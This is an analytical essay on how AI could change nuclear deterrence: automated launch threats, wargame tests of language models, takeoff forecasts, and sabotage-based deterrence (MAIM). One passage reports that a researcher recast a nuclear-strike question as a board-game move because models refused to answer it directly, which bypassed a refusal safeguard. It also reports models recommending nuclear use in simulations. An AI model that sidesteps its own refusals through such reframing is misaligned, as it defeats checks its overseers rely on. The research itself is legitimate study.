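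None of these studies measures how much less carefully officers would check a warning system after years without an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Participants who use an unfamiliar program for a few minutes have no time to develop that kind of trust. The Israeli and West Point results are therefore encouraging about new systems, but they are weak evidence of how officers would treat familiar ones.

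### Threats that a machine would carry out

A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to make credible, because carrying it out could be suicidal. One solution is to give up the ability to back down. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window. A leader might do something similar by putting a machine in charge of the launch.

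Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether this would work. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Russia threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version of the threat, people kept control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected a NATO attack. The working paper, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), gives the detailed results for three groups.

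| Participants | Was the automated threat more believable? | Did it make people less willing to defy Russia? | Did people expect more accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes; strong opposition to defying Russia rose from 11% to 20% | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024, with milder wording | Yes | Not clearly; the difference could have been due to chance | Yes |
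| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No; they put the chance of a launch at about 39% either way | Yes; support for defying Russia was 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The politicians did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can reason or bargain with a computer. Some may also have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

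These results suggest that a state might benefit from the danger that automation adds. In Fearon's auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of war, so a state can raise its bid by automating a launch. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that this would be most tempting for a country that was losing a conventional war or feared an attack on its leadership. If AI gave one state much better conventional forces, a weaker rival might automate its nuclear weapons to deter that state from attacking. Automation could then help preserve the limit that nuclear deterrence places on a state that leads in AI.

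A more effective threat can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that with people in control there is a 50 per cent chance that NATO intervenes and a 10 per cent chance that Russia then launches. The risk of nuclear use is 5 per cent. If automation lowers the chance of intervention to 41 per cent, a fall as large as the one among the politicians, but the machine launches in 90 per cent of cases when NATO intervenes, the risk rises to 37 per cent, even without accidents. In this example, automation would make nuclear use less likely only if it brought the chance of intervention below about 6 per cent.

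A real government would also find it harder to make the threat convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. Other governments would suspect a bluff, and a state would be reluctant to reveal its software because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The effects were modest, and most people did not change their minds. Politicians answering a survey also do not have to abandon an ally or risk a city. The experiment is therefore better evidence that automation changes how people see a threat than that it would change what NATO did.

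### From a simulated launch to the risk of war

Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that AI systems already advise human strategists. An adviser can increase the risk of war only if its advice reaches a leader and changes the decision. A rough formula for the added risk is:

added yearly risk = serious crises per year × chance that AI advice reaches the leader × chance that it recommends nuclear use × chance that the leader launches because of it

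Suppose there is one serious crisis every ten years, AI advice reaches the leader in half of them, and a recommendation to use nuclear weapons has a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch that would not otherwise happen. If the model recommends nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, the added risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, the risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year. Both recommendation rates are within the range that GPT-5.2 produced in different experiments. The other assumptions are guesses, and none of the experiments with language models measured them.

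The formula also leaves out wars that AI might prevent. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers. Such advice could reduce the risk of war if a leader were inclined to attack.

People also behave differently in games than they would in a real crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups that could hack the enemy's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite many crises, so these games probably overstate how willing real leaders would be to use one. League and Dawson note that wargames, unlike real crises, give players a strong bias towards action. This bias may also partly explain the high rates of nuclear use among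 language models.

The 11 to 21 per cent in those wargames is not directly comparable with Payne's 95 per cent because the rules and scenarios were different. For a fair comparison, people and models would have to play the same game. Even then, as Panda and Reddie argue, games played only by models are evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

These experiments also give models unrealistic roles. An official is more likely to ask a model to summarise intelligence or draft a list of options than to choose between war and surrender. Some models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. This let Touchent compare all nine models, but it also bypassed a safeguard that an official asking directly might encounter.

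When an AI model advises leaders, how often it suggests nuclear threats may matter more than how often it recommends launches. A model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike could still include nuclear threats in many of its lists of options, and Jensen and colleagues worry that this could make such threats seem normal. A leader who would never let a machine choose a target might still pick a threat from a list it wrote, and the other side might then escalate.

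The experiments are most reliable when researchers change one thing at a time. Touchent's tests show that a model's advice can change with the language it reasons in, and tests by Jensen and colleagues show that it can change with the country being advised. An armed force could use such tests to reject an unstable model or to find out which questions produce reckless answers. To learn how much the advice affects officials' decisions, researchers would have to give officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare what they decide.

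## How the pace of AI and leaders' beliefs change the ranking

A nuclear state can usually repair a weakness in its deterrent if it has enough time. It can add launchers, buy decoys or replace faulty software. The danger from AI therefore depends partly on how fast the leading state turns better AI into working weapons and sensors, and how fast its rivals notice and respond. Leaders have to guess both speeds, and a wrong guess could start a war that the weapons alone would not have caused.

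### Windows of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state's deterrent is exposed and its countermeasures are not ready. Counting from the day the leading state starts work:

length of window = time until the rival notices + time the rival needs to respond − time the leader needs to finish

If the result is negative, the rival is ready first and no window opens. The table uses invented numbers to show how the parts interact.

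| Leader's project | Time to finish | Rival notices after | Rival's response takes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors in orbit | 5 years | 1 year | 3 years | None |
| The same interceptors, built twice as fast | 2.5 years | 6 months | 3 years | 1 year |
| Software that finds launchers in existing satellite images | 6 months | 2 years | 1 year | 2.5 years |
| The same software, if the rival assumes the worst from the start | 6 months | At once | 1 year | 6 months |

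The software opens a longer window than the interceptors, even though it is easier to counter, because the rival does not know it exists. The last row shows that responding to an undetected threat closes most of the window, which is why a cautious government might do so. However, the same government will also respond to threats that do not exist.

### What a rival can see

Pruet and colleagues warn that a software advance made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to detect from outside. They note that Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet's traffic, and kept it secret for years before anyone published the idea.

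Hardware is much harder to hide. Pimpale's shield would take at least 200 rocket launches a year, and any state with good radars can track what is in orbit. A large network of seabed sensors needs ships to lay it, although a navy could conceal parts of it.

The need for hardware also limits what hidden software can do. Better processing of existing satellite images might expose mobile launchers quickly, but it would help much less in finding a submarine with no sensor nearby. A cyberattack needs no new sensors, so it is the threat most likely to emerge unnoticed.

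Rivals can at least see how much computing power a country has. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and that large data centres use conspicuous amounts of electricity. But a data centre that serves commercial customers can also be used to design torpedoes. In another chapter, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI as in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors could tell military from civilian uses only by looking so closely that they would learn military and commercial secrets.

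Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to turn its country's computing power to national purposes in an emergency. A rival would then know how quickly a civilian industry could become a military one, but not whether it already had.

### Four scenarios

Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases, in which AI might improve gradually as companies spend more on it or abruptly once it passes some threshold. In between, it might be "spiky", with extraordinary ability in a few fields. Vaynman and Volpe expect a fourth possibility, near parity, in which the major powers reach each milestone too close together for the first power there to reshape the international order.

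| Scenario | Channel that comes first | Assumption behind the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual gains | Economic growth, then conventional strength | Rivals can repair their deterrents as fast as AI weakens them |
| Abrupt gains with one leader | Nuclear deterrence, through threats to the second strike | The leader can put the results into service before its rivals copy its AI or protect their weapons |
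| Near parity | Nuclear deterrence, through warning and command | Both sides automate because each fears being slower |
| Uneven ability | Depends on the field; for hacking, nuclear command | Attackers can exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them |

If AI improves gradually, economic growth ranks first because it changes the most, while deterrence still limits what the richer state can do. The state that is behind has little reason to attack, because it would lose by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. Pruet and colleagues add that merely believing there is time to respond has a calming effect.

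The best-known accounts of abrupt gains are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) and the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Both describe how a small early lead could become decisive. In both, AI takes over AI research and each model helps to build a better one. The result is a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it within weeks or months.

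If the United States is seven months ahead of China and its research then runs ten times faster, its lead amounts to almost six years of progress at the old rate. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus" on nuclear deterrence, although she considers it very uncertain. But the leader would not also gain six years of production, so the nuclear channel ranks first in this scenario only if the leader can also build what its AI designs, or can do the damage with software alone.

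A short lead may also tempt the state that has it to attack. Goldstein and Salib, in a commentary for LawAI, suggest that a country with AGI might launch a war of conquest before its rivals develop AGI too. They then ask whether nuclear weapons would deter such a war. A state that expected its lead to last would have less reason to hurry.

Near parity removes the temptation to launch a disarming strike, but leaders still face pressure to act quickly. Brundage fears a "flash war" between automated systems. The danger is greatest in cyber operations and in the assessments that reach leaders, because these can change much faster than aircraft or missile crews can move.

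Uneven ability most closely matches late 2026. AI can prove famous theorems and take over a hardened simulated network, but American factories still struggle to make enough rocket motors. If that pattern continues, hacking will threaten nuclear command before new sensors or interceptors threaten the weapons themselves. Pruet and colleagues give one reason to doubt that the pattern will continue. Models have so far tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the group that reaches one threshold first may reach many first. But these are all intellectual work, so the evidence does not extend to manufacturing.

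### What the forecasts of late 2026 imply

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is a recent forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and the forecasters calculate that AI itself has progressed about 1.7 times as fast as before.

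Their earlier work shows how quickly such forecasts can change. When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). By July they had raised the figure to about 75 per cent. In November they estimated that the boost AI gives to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

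Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI probably could not keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued the other side, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent. Patel has moved towards the shorter forecasts, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

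Any military capability would come later than these dates because it would have to be built. If one state gained a sufficient lead at the end of 2027, Pimpale's two to five years of construction would make a disarming strike possible between the end of 2029 and the end of 2032. If the lead came only in 2040, the strike would become possible between 2042 and 2045. Both periods fall within the planned service life of the American submarines now under construction, so their designers have reason to consider the threat even under Erdil's forecast.

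The arrival of advanced AI soon would also not guarantee one country a clear lead. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. That would bring the two countries closer to parity. But Delaney notes that China might have too little computing power to compete even with the same models.

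The next table shows how much the disagreement about timing matters. For illustration, it uses a 1 per cent chance that a state gains the means for a disarming strike if AI improves gradually.

| Chance of abrupt gains | If abrupt gains lead to a disarming capability 10% of the time | If they do so 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8% overall | 10.8% overall |
| 50% | 5.5% overall | 25.5% overall |

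Moving from odds like Erdil's to odds like Kokotajlo's roughly doubles the overall chance, while changing the assumption about how easily AI becomes a working military capability multiplies it by four or five. Forecasters have given far less attention to how easily AI becomes a military capability, although people who agree on when superintelligence will arrive can disagree completely about this.

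An expert survey could help rank the channels, but not if it produced only a single figure for AI's effect on nuclear risk. That figure would combine the chance of a broken deterrent with the chance of a mistaken launch, and would leave out growth and conventional strength. In a useful survey, the same experts would estimate each effect separately, assuming the same pace of AI progress. The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by Erdil are about when AI will reach certain abilities, not how those abilities would affect security.

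### From fear to larger arsenals and faster launches

Governments will act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argues that the AI race can cause a war only if it gives some leader a new motive to use force and that leader decides that force is worth the risk. Beliefs about AI affect both the motive and the decision. A leader who thinks a rival will soon be capable of a disarming strike has a motive to act, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

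The mildest response to such a fear is to build more weapons. In the late 1950s many American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Their fear built support for a large American programme, and by 1967 the United States had more than 1,000 land-based missiles. The Soviet Union later built a larger force.

Russia's Poseidon drone may be a similar case. Fearon links it partly to the American withdrawal from the treaty that limited missile defences. The existing American system could not stop a large Russian attack, so Russia was responding mainly to what the system might become. Pimpale expects military AI projects to change other states' policies in the same way, long before anyone completes them.

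A frightened government might also prepare to launch faster, which costs less than new submarines and takes effect sooner. Suppose a government sees a 1 per cent chance that a rival will disarm it in the next 20 years. It adopts launch on warning, which removes this danger but adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a launch by mistake. Over 20 years, the chance of a mistaken launch is about 2 per cent, twice the danger the policy was meant to prevent. Fear of losing the deterrent can therefore cause mistaken launches, even if AI never finds a submarine. Similarly, Horowitz writes that states that trust their second-strike forces tend to be more cautious with AI.

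The most dangerous response is a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong. A government that thinks only about costs and benefits would attack if:

believed chance of being disarmed × loss if disarmed × chance that the attack prevents it > cost of attacking

Suppose a government would lose 100 units by being disarmed, and an attack has an even chance of preventing that. If the government would lose 20 units by attacking, an attack is worthwhile only if it believes the chance of being disarmed is above 40 per cent. If it would lose 60, as it well might against a nuclear state, attacking is not worthwhile even if the government is certain it would otherwise be disarmed. But if it would lose only 2 units through covert sabotage, a chance above 4 per cent is enough. This is why secret attacks on AI projects are much more likely than missile strikes. Mueller similarly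 argues that a state that expects to escape blame is hard to deter with threats of retaliation.

There is no exact precedent for a preventive attack to stop a rival from winning the race to AGI. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the AGI race.

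Mueller is not especially pessimistic, though. Leaders usually avoid knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. China might even be content to let the United States build AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and make better use of it, in which case it would prefer spying to sabotage. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, but AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate this when seeking investors.

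### Would a faster race be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. Her chapter in a volume written with colleagues starts from Robert Jervis's security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another because neither can be sure what the other intends. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when each knew little about the other. If uncertainty causes wars, a quick and fairly open transition to AGI could be safer than a long and secretive one. AGI might then help governments simulate crises and see how a rival would interpret their moves.

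Brundage considers speed a danger in itself. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety, and governments lose the time they need to build institutions. The superpowers took many years to develop stable ideas about deterrence and set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests and the size of training runs, but she admits that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't. Those indicators also describe AI models, while a nuclear state mainly needs to know whether a rival is using such models to hunt its submarines. Clear information could also make war more likely, because China would have a stronger reason to attack if it knew for certain that the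 United States would be able to disarm it in a year than if it were unsure.

Kreps also wrote in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the uncertain period will be short, as she would like, but governments will have little time to make it open.

### Deterring AI dominance by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage its projects rather than wait to see whether it succeeds, and that the expectation of sabotage deters such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and present it both as a description of the great powers' current situation and as a policy to strengthen. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* applies the idea to the United States, which might threaten Chinese data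 centres if China were close to superintelligence, and to China and Russia, which might threaten American ones if the United States were close.

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Main argument for | Main argument against | Delaney's estimate |
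|---|---|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | A small lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research | Chinese nuclear weapons might survive even superintelligence | 70% |
| China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | China could not rely on American promises once the United States had such power | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up | 60% |
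| The United States backs down | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | It could move its AI projects to hardened sites underground and carry on | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that sabotage and the threat of it will hold American AI back. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how much the proposal depends on nuclear deterrence. A state that is confident in its second strike has much less reason to sabotage another country's AI. If China gained that confidence and the first estimate fell by half, the overall figure would fall to about 13 per cent.

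China's options run from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to killing researchers, firing conventional missiles and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. Delaney thinks that escalating slowly could show the United States where China's limits are and leave time to negotiate. But American armed forces and businesses increasingly depend on the same AI infrastructure, so the United States might mistake a limited attack for the start of a wider war.

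The analogy with mutual assured destruction is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to be based on a forecast of the threat, so a government that overestimates its rival's AI could attack without cause. Sabotage also has to come early, because, as Pimpale points out, attacking the leader's training runs is too late once it has trained sufficiently capable models. Threatening to respond in kind may not deter sabotage, because a state that is losing the AI race would gladly sacrifice its own weaker projects to destroy its rival's stronger ones, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

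According to Delaney, supporters of MAIM might put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch their progress. Weaker security would also make the models easier to steal. The balance could last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly racing ahead.

### Reassurance and riding it out

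Other proposals try to reduce the fear itself. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on resilience. Its name recalls the nuclear choice between launching on warning and riding out an attack before responding. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. The strategy would not aim to win the AI race or limit its pace.

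The rideout strategy has the advantage of not relying on anyone's forecast. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, spare data centres and protected networks will be useful, and if it arrives in 2050, the country will have lost only money and some efficiency. However, the costs are considerable, and a government has to pay most of them in advance. Mueller also warns that protecting some targets may achieve little if an attacker can choose others. Companies that own the data centres may refuse to slow down for a danger they do not believe in.

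A more ambitious approach would slow AI itself. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this plan but does not predict it. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual members of the group give the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or weaken seriously within ten years. Friedman objects that a shared interest in avoiding disaster is not enough for a bargain, because each side also needs a reason to keep its word.

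Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest step, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring it to run on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing access to markets. If the cartel worked, rivals could observe some of the military AI they now have to guess about. But a state that wanted to hide a submarine-hunting program would still have a strong incentive to run it on civilian machines.

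Reassurance and protection can also conflict. Mueller notes that a state cannot both shield its data centres from attack and leave them exposed to prove that it means no harm, and that sharing technology may calm a rival but make it stronger. He finds few such drawbacks to better methods of tracing cyberattacks, which would make covert sabotage riskier for the attacker and retaliation against the wrong country less likely.
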